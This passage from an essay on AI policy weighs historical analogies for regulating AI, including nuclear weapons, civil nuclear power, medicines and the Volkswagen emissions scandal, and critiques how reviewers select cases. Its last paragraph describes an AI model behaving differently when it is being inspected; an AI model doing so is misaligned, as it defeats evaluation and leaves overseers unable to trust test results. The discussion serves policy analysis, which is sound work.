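The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) accepts that there is "no perfect analogue for AI". Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, that it has no equivalent of uranium, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

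Hatz thinks this criticism overlooks many uses of analogies. She found in her review that researchers also use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to identify policies that would fail, and to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. For example, a comparison can usefully show that nuclear inspections would not work for software because the technologies differ.

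Hatz is right that such uses remain valid despite the differences between nuclear weapons and AI, but they provide less evidence than a case of a policy working. A concept can be clear and still not apply to AI, and a government that once considered a radical plan may have been right to drop it. A policy's failure with nuclear weapons is a warning for AI only if the cause of that failure also applies to AI. Hatz's method also favours her conclusion. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most researchers who had considered the comparison and abandoned it would be missing.

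The choice of cases can determine the conclusion. Thalidomide and the American stent trials support giving a regulator the power to block a product, while the drug lag is evidence against it. The Ada Lovelace Institute looks to medicines, food, finance, transport and energy, all of which governments regulate heavily. Personal computers and the early internet, which spread with little prior approval, could just as easily be used to support the opposite lesson. Neither list can show what difference regulation made, because each omits the cases needed for comparison.

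A fairer method is to decide which features matter before looking at how each case turned out. Kierans and colleagues do some of this. They accept that nuclear weapons are a poor match for AI and use civil nuclear power instead, because it is a useful technology that can cause rare and very large accidents. They also prefer to match each legal tool to a type of harm rather than find one model for all of AI. Under that approach, wrong medical advice from chatbots resembles factory pollution, which is frequent and measurable, while the theft of a dangerous model is closer to the spread of weapons material.

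Some features of AI have few precedents. For example, an AI model may behave differently because it is being inspected, which a reactor does not do. The closest precedent may be Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Outside researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose and could eventually explain it, whereas a developer whose model behaves differently in tests may not know why.
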